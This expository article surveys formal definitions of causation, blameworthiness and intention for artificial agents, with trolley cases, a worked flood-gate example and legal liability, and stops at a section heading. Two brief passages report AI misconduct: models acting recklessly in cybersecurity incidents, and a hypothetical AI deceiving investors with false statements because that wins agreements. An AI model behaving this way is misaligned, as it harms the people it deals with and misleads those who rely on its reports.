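# Formal definitions of blameworthiness, intention and foreseeability for artificial agents

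## The problem and the causal models used to state it

Law and everyday morality distinguish between harm a person aims at, harm they foresee but don't aim at, and harm they should have foreseen. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have tried to turn these distinctions into exact definitions. Such a definition determines, from an agent's options, beliefs and preferences, how much the agent is to blame for an outcome, or whether it intended that outcome. The agent may be a person or an artificial system such as a driverless car, a robot or a software assistant. Many of the definitions use causal models, which are sets of variables with equations describing how each variable depends on the others. Most of the test cases for these definitions come from moral philosophy.

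### Two trolley cases

The best-known test cases are two stories about a runaway trolley. In the plain version, the trolley is heading for five people who are trapped on the track. A bystander can pull a lever to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person who is also trapped. In the loop version, the side track curves back and rejoins the main line, so the diverted trolley would still reach the five if the body of the person on the side track did not stop it.

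Philippa Foot posed the original problem, in which the trolley's driver makes the choice. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, put a bystander at the switch and added the loop. In both of her versions, one person dies if the bystander acts and five die otherwise, but the one person plays a different part in each. Thomson tests for this by supposing that the person on the side track vanished just before the bystander acted. The bystander could still save the five in the plain version but not in the loop. In that respect, the loop resembles a case in which a surgeon cuts up a healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients. Everyone Thomson asked condemned the surgeon's act.

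People judge the two trolley cases slightly differently. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the plain version, 72% in the loop, and 51% when it meant pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. This order was the same in all 42 countries. Pushing the man also involves physical force, which the loop does not, so the nine-point gap between the plain version and the loop better indicates how much it matters to people that the victim's body stops the trolley. The participants were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men.

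Thomson shared this discomfort but thought it a poor guide. She argued that an extra stretch of track cannot make a major moral difference, so the bystander may also turn the trolley in the loop case. If she is right, needing the victim cannot be what makes the surgeon's act wrong. Thomson looked for the explanation in the victim's rights instead.

### The doctrine of double effect

An older answer puts the weight on exactly this difference. According to the doctrine of double effect, an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence so long as the aim is to stay alive and the force is no more than necessary. Later Catholic writers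 set four conditions, all of which must hold:

- The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
- The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
- The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Some versions add a duty to look for less harmful alternatives. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that the agent must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. The doctrine therefore does not excuse every harm that the agent foresees but does not intend. A doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine may intend only relief, but the benefit is far too small to justify killing the patient.

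Gould's *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect* gives the usual illustration, in which two wartime planners choose the same target. A "strategic bomber" wants to destroy a military site and foresees that civilians nearby will die. A "terror bomber" attacks the site to kill those civilians and frighten the rest. The doctrine allows the strategic bomber's raid if the military gain is in proportion to the deaths, but forbids the terror bomber's, although the physical act is the same. Gould accepts that the distinction is real but finds the doctrine too permissive. Other critics, including the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, doubt that anyone has explained why the distinction should matter morally.

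In the plain trolley case, the bystander seems to meet all four conditions. Turning the trolley saves the five, and the death on the side track does nothing to help them. In the loop case, the third condition seems not to be met, since the trolley stops only because it hits someone. That would explain the extra unease, but judgments about these cases are not settled enough to test a theory. Some defenders of the doctrine hold that it does not permit turning the trolley even in the plain case, and Thomson herself argued in 2008 that a bystander should not turn it.

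The conditions also use "intends" and "means" without defining them. A human reader can understand these terms from experience, but a programmer who wants a machine to follow the doctrine has to define them. Several researchers have written formal versions of the doctrine for that reason.

### What designers and courts need

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that AI agents that act with people or on their behalf will need some way to evaluate moral responsibility. Suppose a designer wants a driverless car to accept small foreseen risks to pedestrians but never to use a pedestrian as a means of stopping. The designer has to state that difference in terms the car's planning software can compute. Developers also need the distinction when they examine what a system did. For example, Anthropic (2026),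 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, classed some of its models' conduct as reckless and regretted an earlier claim about the models' beliefs that had relied on the models' own statements.

In England and Wales, a claimant in negligence must prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach of duty, and that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable. Most criminal offences also require a state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. The Law Commission of England and Wales (2025), in *AI and the Law*, notes that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. A court therefore has to ask what some person or company knew.

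In one of the Law Commission's examples, a company leaves its dealings with investors to an AI system. The system learns that false statements win more agreements, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. To convict the company of making false statements, a prosecutor would have to show that it knew of them, or that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If neither can be proved, nobody is criminally liable. The Commission calls such outcomes "liability gaps", and leaves open whether any given gap needs closing. Under present law, then, the system's own intention does not determine liability. But a court that asks what the company could have foreseen has to consider the system's behaviour, including whether the falsehoods were a freak error or its regular means of getting agreements.

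### Variables, equations and interventions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner build on a framework that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal model in this framework has exogenous variables, which take their values from factors outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the other variables. One endogenous variable, the action variable A, ranges over the actions open to the agent.

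For the plain trolley case three such variables are enough. A is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. O₁ is 1 if the five die, and O₂ is 1 if the person on the side track dies. The equations are

O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A.

A background variable determines which action the agent actually takes. A setting assigns a value to every background variable. No variable in these models can affect itself through others, so solving the equations in order for a given setting yields exactly one value for each variable.

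An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting A to 1 gives O₁ = 0 and O₂ = 1, meaning the five live and the one dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write [A = a]φ for the statement that outcome φ would hold if the agent did a. Interventions can also set outcomes. If A stays at 1 and O₂ is set to 0, the person on the side track survives and O₁ is still 0, so the five still live. In a model of the loop, the equation for the five would include the collision, so an intervention that removed the collision would make the five die. Thomson's vanishing workman is an informal intervention of this kind, although the result for the loop depends on whether the model has separate variables for the collision and the death.

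Halpern and Pass (2025) explain in *Causality Without Causal Models* that intervening on a variable affects what lies downstream of it but leaves its own causes unchanged. People sometimes reason backward from a changed outcome to what must have been different beforehand, but the standard framework leaves out this "backtracking".

### What the agent believes and wants

An agent seldom knows for certain which equations are true or which setting it is in. Its epistemic state, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, has three parts:

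- the combinations of causal model and setting that the agent considers possible;
- a probability for each combination, as things stand before the agent acts;
- a utility for each world, where a world is a complete list of values for the endogenous variables.

Utility is a number that says how much the agent prefers a world. To find the expected utility of an action, one takes each possible combination s, intervenes to set the action, looks up the utility of the world that results, and weights it by the probability of s:

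EU(a) = Σ Pr(s) × u(world that results from a in s).

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. They need this assumption for intention in particular, because they use it to work out what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. They concede that agents do not "have" complete probabilities and utilities, that working them out takes effort, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right decision rule. Unlike a person, an agent whose designers wrote down its probabilities and utilities avoids part of this difficulty.

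### When an action is the cause

Blame for a particular harm depends on its actual causes, the events that brought it about on that occasion, rather than on general tendencies such as "smoking causes lung cancer." The natural starting point for identifying actual causes is the lawyer's but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A.

The but-for test fails in an example where two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. The test therefore implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause, but almost everyone thinks it was.

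Halpern and Pass work through the case with five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits (SH), Billy's rock hits the intact bottle (BH), and the bottle shatters (BS). The equations for the last three are:

- SH = 1 exactly when ST = 1;
- BH = 1 exactly when BT = 1 and SH = 0;
- BS = 1 exactly when SH = 1 or BH = 1.

When both children throw, SH is 1, BH is 0 and the bottle breaks. If ST is set to 0, SH drops to 0, BH rises to 1 and the bottle still breaks, so the but-for test fails. The remedy is to freeze BH at 0, its actual value, since Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Setting ST to 0 then leaves the bottle whole, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw does not, because the same test would require freezing SH at 0, and its actual value is 1.

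*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) turns this reasoning into a definition with three conditions. An event X is an actual cause of an outcome if all three hold. First, X and the outcome both happened. Second, some change to X would have prevented the outcome if some set of other variables, possibly empty, had been held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions. The third condition excludes irrelevant events. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

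An earlier version let the analyst suppose things that had not happened, such as Billy not throwing, and then needed a further condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. The model also needs the two variables for hitting. If it records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy's and Billy's throws are related to the breaking in exactly the same way, and no definition can distinguish them.

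Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of cause is the right one, so he instead shows that his definition is useful. He also proves that it agrees with its two predecessors whenever an event passes the but-for test. Much of the dispute over harder cases can be set aside here, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions of blame and intention would not change if another counterfactual definition of cause replaced his.

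### Causation, blameworthiness and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as three separate ingredients of moral responsibility. Causation depends on what actually happened. The degree of blameworthiness, a number from 0 to 1, depends on what the agent could expect before acting and on how much it would have had to sacrifice to act differently, so luck in the outcome does not change it. Intention, meaning whether the agent acted in order to bring about an outcome, also depends on its beliefs and preferences at the time.

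Causation, intention and blameworthiness do not always occur together. Someone who plants a bomb that fails to go off intended a death but did not cause one. The bystander who pulls the lever in the standard trolley case causes the death on the side track and, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's terms, is fully blameworthy for it, but does not intend it. They admit that "blameworthy" is an odd word for someone who saved five people, and that others would say "responsible".

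They offer no formula for combining the three because they think it is unclear how blame and intention should be weighed together. They cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman that give some reason for keeping the three separate. When people judged how wrong an act was, they looked mostly at the agent's state of mind, but when they judged punishment, they also considered what the act had caused.

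### The flood-gate agent

An invented case with small numbers makes it easier to compare definitions. An artificial agent is in charge of the flood gates above a village, and the river is rising. It has three options:

- do nothing, in which case five village houses flood;
- divert the water, which keeps the village dry but floods one farmhouse with probability 0.9;
- close the gates by hand, which keeps every house dry at a labour cost of 12.

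Each flooded house costs 10. The agent's utility is minus the total cost.

The causal model of this case has an action variable A with three values and three outcome variables: V (the village floods), F (the farmhouse floods) and L (the agent does the heavy labour). The only uncertainty is a background variable U, which is 1 if diverted water would reach the farmhouse and 0 if it would drain away first. V is 1 exactly when the agent does nothing, L is 1 exactly when it closes the gates, and F is 1 exactly when it diverts the water and U is 1. The utility of a world is −50V − 10F − 12L.

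| Action | Utility if U = 1 (probability 0.9) | Utility if U = 0 (probability 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Divert the water | −10 | 0 | −9 |
| Close the gates by hand | −12 | −12 | −12 |

The agent diverts the water, knowing that the farmhouse will probably flood and that closing the gates would have kept it dry. The agent would make the same choice if flooding were certain, since losing one house costs 10 and the labour costs 12.

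## Blame as a foreseen difference in probability, reduced by the cost of the alternative

The flood-gate agent diverts the river, expecting to flood the farmhouse with probability 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner determine its degree of blame for the flood by comparing its choice with each alternative, considering how much more likely the choice made the flood and how much more the alternative would have cost.

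### The difference in probability

Let a be the action the agent took, a′ an alternative and φ a bad outcome. Using the agent's probabilities from before it acted, one works out how likely φ is under each action and takes the difference:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([A = a]φ) − Pr([A = a′]φ)).

If the action made the outcome less likely than the alternative would have, δ is 0, not negative. In the plain trolley case, pulling the lever raises the probability of a death on the side track from 0 to 1, so δ is 1. An agent that believes it cannot affect φ has a δ of 0 against every alternative, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not blame it, provided its beliefs are reasonable. For a drunk driver or a careless doctor, they would use the probabilities the driver or doctor should have assigned.

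An agent is to blame only for outcomes that an alternative action would have made less likely. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If it pulls, five die anyway and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent that leaves the lever alone bears no blame for the five, because it could not have saved them. For the sixth death, the difference in probability δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that judging blame separately for each outcome fits legal practice, since a prosecutor choosing charges usually asks which particular outcomes the defendant is to blame for.

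### The cost of acting otherwise

Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life, but only by giving up his own. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Here δ is 1, the largest value possible, yet few people would blame Bob. The definition therefore reduces blame when the alternative would have cost the agent more than the action it chose. The cost may be effort, time, emotional strain or, as in Bob's case, death.

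To measure cost, the modeller picks out some outcome variables as "action-cost variables". For each setting s, one starts from the world as it is in s, changes only the cost variables to the values that action a would give them, and notes how far utility falls. The expected cost of a is the average fall:

c(a) = Σ Pr(s) × [u(world in s) − u(world in s with the cost variables as a would set them)].

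In the flood-gate case, the obvious cost variable is L, the heavy labour, so closing the gates by hand costs 12, while diverting and doing nothing each cost 0.

The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ relative to a′ is then

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the fraction the mitigation factor. If the alternative costs no more than the action taken, the factor is 1 and the blame is δ. Otherwise the factor shrinks as the extra cost grows, at a rate set by the constant N. N must be larger than the cost of any available action, so the factor never reaches 0. A large N makes cost nearly irrelevant. If dying costs Bob 100, his blame is about 0.01 with N = 101 but 0.9 with N = 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer no rule for choosing N. They expect it to vary with the situation and concede that the size of the reduction is partly subjective.

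The last step is to take the largest value over all the alternatives, so an agent can't escape blame by pointing to an alternative that was useless or had a very high cost if another was effective and had a low cost.

### The flood-gate agent's blame for the farmhouse

With N = 20, the agent that diverts the water has these degrees of blameworthiness for the flooded farmhouse:

- relative to closing the gates by hand, 0.9 × (20 − 12)/20 = 0.36;
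- relative to doing nothing, 0.9 × (20 − 0)/20 = 0.9.

The maximum is 0.9 because the calculation concerns only the farmhouse. Doing nothing would certainly have kept it dry and would have required no labour. The result looks perverse, since doing nothing would also have flooded five houses in the village, but the village affects neither δ nor the cost. For the same reason, the bystander in the plain trolley case counts as fully blameworthy for the one death.

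If the agent had done nothing, its blame would have been 0 for the farmhouse and 1 for the village. The definition has no step for weighing one outcome against another. A designer who wanted an agent to keep its blame low would have to add that step.

The degree of blame also depends on how one describes the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow φ to be any logical combination of events, so the outcome can be "at least one house floods". Its probability is 1 if the agent does nothing, 0.9 if it diverts and 0 if it closes the gates. The comparison with doing nothing now contributes no blame, because diverting made this outcome less likely. The comparison with closing the gates still gives 0.36, which is now the maximum, so the agent's blame drops from 0.9 to 0.36 although its action, beliefs and costs are the same.

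The rule for N also has the strange effect that adding an expensive option can raise the agent's blame, even if nobody would seriously consider that option. Suppose the agent had a fourth option of evacuating the whole valley, at a cost of 100. N would then have to exceed 100, and the blame relative to closing by hand would rise from 0.36 to at least 0.79.

### Whether the village's loss can count as a cost

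One could also bring the village into the calculation by treating its flooding as a cost of doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of cost variables partly to the modeller, but they demand two properties:

- Setting the cost variables as any action would set them never raises utility.
- Leaving some of the cost variables out never makes an action look more costly.

Whether V, the flooding of the village, has these properties depends on the starting world. In the actual world, the agent diverts the water and the village is dry. Doing nothing instead would set V to 1 and lower utility by 50, and no action would improve on a dry village, so V has the properties. In a world where the agent does nothing, the village is flooded. Diverting the water would then set V to 0 and raise utility, so V lacks them.

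Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the properties to hold in every setting. Taken literally, this requirement would exclude even L, because in a setting where the agent is already closing the gates, any other action would spare it the labour. The requirement makes sense only relative to a fixed starting point, and they do not specify one. The shorter conference version of their paper replaces the first property with the condition that the resulting utility be zero or less. Every world in the flood-gate case meets that condition, but V still lacks the other property if the starting point is doing nothing.

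*Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) implements the definition in software and simplifies the cost of an action to minus its expected utility over all outcomes, so a loss to anyone counts. In general, this agrees with the original definition only if every outcome variable is a cost variable, though Hammond and Belle regard the two as equivalent. By their measure, doing nothing has a cost of 50, closing the gates 12 and diverting 9.

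The table gives the agent's blame for the farmhouse under each choice. Once the village counts, N must exceed 50, so the lower rows use N = 60.

| What counts as a cost | N | Relative to closing by hand | Relative to doing nothing | Overall blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 20 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labour | 60 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labour and the village's loss | 60 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
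| All losses | 60 | 0.855 | 0.285 | 0.855 |

Counting the village removes most of the blame relative to doing nothing, but the overall figure falls only to 0.72 because, with the larger N, the labour of closing the gates reduces blame less. Blame rises again when all losses count, because diverting then has an expected loss of 9 from the farmhouse itself, so closing the gates would have meant a net sacrifice of only 3.

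Hammond and Belle's results include a case much like Bob's. Their system learned utilities from people's answers about what they would do about a runaway train. Participants could do nothing, flip a switch that works with probability 0.6, push whoever was on the side track in front of the train, which works with probability 0.8, or jump in front of it themselves and save everyone else. With five people on the main track and one on the side track, flipping the switch had a blame of 0.307 for the deaths of the five. Pushing would have reduced the probability of those deaths by only a further 0.2, so the score evidently comes from the comparison with self-sacrifice, which would have reduced it by 0.4. Hammond and Belle had set N to 1, with utilities between 0 and 1, so the cost of the agent's own life removed only about a quarter of the blame for not sacrificing it.

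### Praise and the default action

The formula gives implausible results for good outcomes. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, Bob's "blameworthiness" for Tom's survival is 1 because Bob could have shot him, yet nobody would praise Bob for that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define praiseworthiness separately, comparing the action only with a default action, which is usually doing nothing or doing what people expect. An agent earns praise only for outcomes it intended, though it can be to blame for unintended ones. Praise should also grow with the cost of the action, as when a rescuer risks death.

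Their measure starts with how much the action raised the probability of the good outcome above the default, and then adds part of the remaining distance to 1, depending on cost. An agent may have spent great effort on some other goal, so they count only the cost of the cheapest action that would have worked at least as well. In the printed formula, the share added is

(M − c(a₀) + c(a′)) / M,

where a₀ is the default, a′ is that cheapest action and M is a constant like N. This share is above 1 whenever a′ costs more than the default, so the total can exceed 1, which is the very problem they were trying to avoid. Using (c(a′) − c(a₀))/M instead would give the behaviour they describe. With that correction, an action that raised the chance of a rescue by 0.5, at a cost of half of M, would earn 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, provided nothing cheaper would have worked as well.

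Even then, cost matters only when success is uncertain. Suppose the flood-gate agent's goal is to keep the village dry, and its default is to do nothing. Diverting the water and closing the gates by hand both raise the probability of a dry village from 0 to 1, so both earn the full praise of 1, and the heavy labour of closing the gates adds nothing. Likewise, someone certain to save a life at terrible personal cost gets no more praise than someone certain to save it by pressing a button. This defeats much of the purpose of including cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hoped to run experiments on how people assign praise.

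### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

Many philosophers have held that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Harry Frankfurt devised a counterexample in 1969. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and waits to see whether Jones poisons Smith's drink. If Jones does not, Black will hand him a gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones, who may not know that Black is there, poisons the drink of his own accord, and Smith dies.

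In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's terms, the poisoning is an actual cause of the death, because Smith lives if one removes the poison while holding fixed that Black did no persuading. Jones also intended the death. Leaving cost aside, his blame equals the probability he gave to Smith's surviving if he did not use the poison. If Jones has never heard of Black, that probability may be close to 1. If he thinks Black would succeed with probability 0.7, his blame is 0.3, and if he is certain Black would succeed, his blame is 0.

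Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend assigning zero blame with a more realistic example, in which Jones votes for Smith in an election and the army will install Smith if he loses. If the army were certain to succeed, they think it reasonable that Jones bears no blame for Smith's victory. In practice nobody could be certain of that, so some blame would remain. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible for an outcome merely because each agent thought it was certain.

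*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) requires more than a change in probability. It counts an agent as responsible only if the agent had an action that would have guaranteed prevention, whatever other agents did. In its example, a car and a lorry collide whenever the car's driver brakes, so the lorry driver had no action that was sure to prevent the crash and is not responsible for it. If we treat chance like another agent's move, this test would also clear the agent who doesn't pull the lever in the case of the six victims, because pulling it would have cut the sixth person's risk from 1 to 0.2 without guaranteeing survival. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives that agent a blame of 0.8 if pulling the lever costs nothing. A graded measure seems better suited to machines that act under uncertainty, since they can rarely guarantee an outcome.

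### Overfishing and the blame of groups

Low blame is harder to accept when many agents bring about a harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die out. One fisherman's choice makes a difference only if exactly nine others overfish. Each considers that very unlikely, so each has a degree of blame close to 0. One cannot call their beliefs unreasonable either, since at least ten others did overfish.

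Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed this difficulty. Each of the hundred fishermen may get far less than an equal share of the blame, although the fishermen as a single agent could have saved the fish and would have a degree of blame close to 1.

Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by first measuring the group's blame. They compare the actual probability of the outcome with its probability under some arrangement the group could have made, such as fines for overfishing, and reduce the difference according to what the arrangement would have cost. Fishermen who share no common language would find it very costly to coordinate, so the group would bear little blame. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. If the group is assembled one member at a time, each member's share is the average amount of blame that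 member adds on joining, taken over all possible orders of arrival. If the fishermen are all alike and their joint blame is 1, each gets 0.01.

H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only this rule satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, a member's share doesn't depend on their name, and a member who adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share in the first.

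Friedenberg and Halpern consider a seven-member committee that needs four yes votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. One of them believes that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that n members applying social pressure could have raised everyone's chance by 5n percentage points at a cost of 100n. Changing her own vote would have cost a further 2,000. Given these beliefs, the committee's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her blame would be 0.120 and the committee's would be unchanged. If she thought each member's pressure would add only 3 points, the committee's blame would fall to 0.317, while hers would rise slightly, to 0.079. A group that is less able to persuade its members is less to blame, but an individual vote can matter more. Even a member who voted yes has a blame of 0.022, because she could have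 pressured the others.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that the Shapley value can put more blame on whoever contributes more to a shared task. They instead apply the difference in probability to a whole way of working. In one test, an AI system diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays and passed the cases it was unsure of to a "doctor", played by a stronger image classifier. A score that penalises both missed and false diagnoses fell from 0.896 when the doctor handled every case to 0.831 with this arrangement. They treat the drop as the blame for bringing in the AI, although it is not strictly a difference in the probability of error and includes no reduction for the time saved.

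In 83 of the team's 158 errors, the AI decided the case itself and the doctor would have made the same mistake. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI and its designers responsible for these errors because, they argue, an AI system should always consider whether asking a human might help. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, an AI that knew the doctor would also err would not be to blame for not asking.

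### The earlier measure: responsibility by counting changes

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) had proposed a measure that deals with shared outcomes directly. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If the event was not a cause, its responsibility is 0. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. If all 100 fishermen overfish, 90 others would have to hold back before one man's catch mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/91, close to an equal share.

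These numbers need not add up to 1. Eleven voters with 1/6 each have a total of 11/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds a case in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. The voter with eight votes has a responsibility of 1, and the voter with three has 1/2, because those three votes would decide the result if the other voter split the eight votes four and four.

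Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected before acting, averaged over the settings it considered possible. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen kills a prisoner. Only one marksman has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula also gives 1/10 if holding fire has no cost, since each marksman's shot raised the probability of death by that much.

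The two measures disagree when something else would have produced the outcome anyway. A voter who is sure of an 11–0 result has a blame of 1/6 by Chockler and Halpern's measure and 0 by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. If Jones is certain that Black would succeed, the figures are 1 and 0, provided that under the earlier measure one can suppose that Black stays idle even without the poison. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure as the expected value of an actual-causation quantity. That description fits the earlier measure better, because the later formula uses only the probability of the outcome under different actions, with no test for actual causes.

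Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definition of blame. Under this definition, President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they add that judging the morality of his decision would also require looking at what else he could have done. Their measure gives the flood-gate agent a blame of 0.9 for the farmhouse, however much labour closing the gates would have taken.

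### How hard the measures are to compute

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness is comparatively easy to compute because it does not test for actual causes. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of settings the agent considers possible and the number of available actions, which are two and three for the flood-gate agent. Finding actual causes is much harder in the worst case, because it requires searching through sets of variables to hold fixed and then checking that no smaller cause would suffice. Chockler and Halpern show that computing a degree of responsibility takes repeated searches of about that difficulty.

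The number of settings can itself become enormous, however. Twenty yes-or-no variables already allow about a million combinations, and the worst-case running times that Hammond and Belle calculate grow exponentially with the number of variables. Their software reduces the number of combinations by ruling out impossible ones in advance. In their three experiments, this left 52 combinations out of 4,096, 4,800 out of about 2.1 million, and 180 out of about 8.4 million. The calculated running times do not include the time needed to learn the probabilities and utilities from data.

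## Responsibility as a failure to minimise the chance of causing harm

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the flood-gate agent's degree of blameworthiness is the same whether or not the farmhouse floods, because it depends only on what the agent expected. Under a competing group of definitions, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it caused that outcome and could have chosen an act less likely to cause it.

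### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The best-known definition of this kind comes from Braham and van Hees (2012), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. An agent is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The agent chose its act autonomously.
- The act was a cause of the outcome.
- The agent had a reasonable alternative that it believed was less likely to be a cause of the outcome.

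Braham and van Hees use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for causation, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all held and together guaranteed the outcome, but would not have guaranteed it without the act. In a draft of the same paper, Braham and van Hees (2009) describe three walkers who lift a fallen tree trunk off a jogger. Two people would have been enough, so the but-for test implies that none of the three caused the rescue. All three did according to the NESS test, because any two of them form a sufficient set in which each is necessary.

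In another of their examples, two snipers shoot a victim and both bullets pierce the heart at the same moment. Neither sniper could have saved the victim, but each could have avoided being a cause of the death by not shooting. Both are therefore responsible, even if each was certain that the other would shoot. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, snipers who were certain of this would have no blame.

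The word "reasonable" plays the same role as cost in that formula, but as a threshold rather than a gradual reduction. Suppose a carjacker threatens to kill a driver, takes the car and uses it in a bank robbery. The driver helped to cause the robbery but is not responsible for it, because the only alternative was to risk death. Braham and van Hees leave the standard of reasonableness open.

If the farmhouse floods, the flood-gate agent caused the flood. Diverting the water had a 0.9 chance of flooding the farmhouse and the other two options had no chance of doing so, so the agent is responsible if either alternative was reasonable. Doing nothing was plausibly unreasonable, because it would flood five houses. The blameworthiness formula, by contrast, has no step for excluding that option from the comparison. If doing nothing is ruled out, the agent is responsible for the farmhouse only if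 one can reasonably demand labour worth 12 to protect a house worth 10.

### Causes that work through a chain

Braham and van Hees use game theory, in which the players' strategies determine the outcome without intermediate events. Beckers objects that such a model cannot represent one bullet arriving before another. If the first sniper's bullet kills the victim and the second misses because the victim has collapsed, only the first sniper caused the death. A model that records only who fired treats the two snipers alike, as it did Suzy and Billy. Strategies can also be conditional, so in Frankfurt's case Black's plan to step in if Jones does not use the poison counts as a cause of Smith's death, although Black never acts. Braham and van Hees acknowledged this difficulty in their draft and recommended applying the test to the moves people actually make.

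Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, restated the definition using causal models and allowed causation to pass along a chain if each link meets the NESS test. This gives the right answer about the two bullets, but it also has the absurd consequence that the first sniper can cause the death by holding fire. In that case the first bullet does not hit, so the second one does, and the victim dies. Each link in this chain meets the test.

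To avoid this result, Beckers later added a condition and called the new test "counterfactual NESS". The act must cause the outcome along some path of variables, and there must be an alternative act that would not have caused it along that path or any part of it. If the first sniper had fired, the shot would have caused the death through the first bullet alone. That shorter path is part of the longer one, so holding fire no longer counts as a cause.

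Beckers prefers this test to Halpern's definition partly because of an example by the philosophers Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders the gang to join in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Nobody would have fired without the leader's decision, so only the leader's act passes the but-for test. Halpern's definition excludes the followers because it allows no superfluous parts in a cause. Under Beckers's test, the leader and the followers are all causes.

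Beckers's test has a weakness that he had earlier found in Halpern's definition. In his 2019 example, Jones injects a patient with a drug, hoping to trigger a fatal allergic reaction, and succeeds. Jones does not know that the patient has a disease that would have been fatal without the drug. Halpern's definition implies that the injection did not cause the death. If the disease is replaced by a gunman who would have shot the patient had Jones not given the injection, and the model includes a variable for the shot, the definition implies that the injection did cause the death. Beckers objected that one intermediate event should not reverse the judgment, but his later test reverses it too. With the disease, withholding the drug leads directly to death, and every variable on that path is also on the path from injection through allergic reaction to death. With the gunman, the alternative path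 includes the shot, which is not on the original path.

### The bomb with two switches

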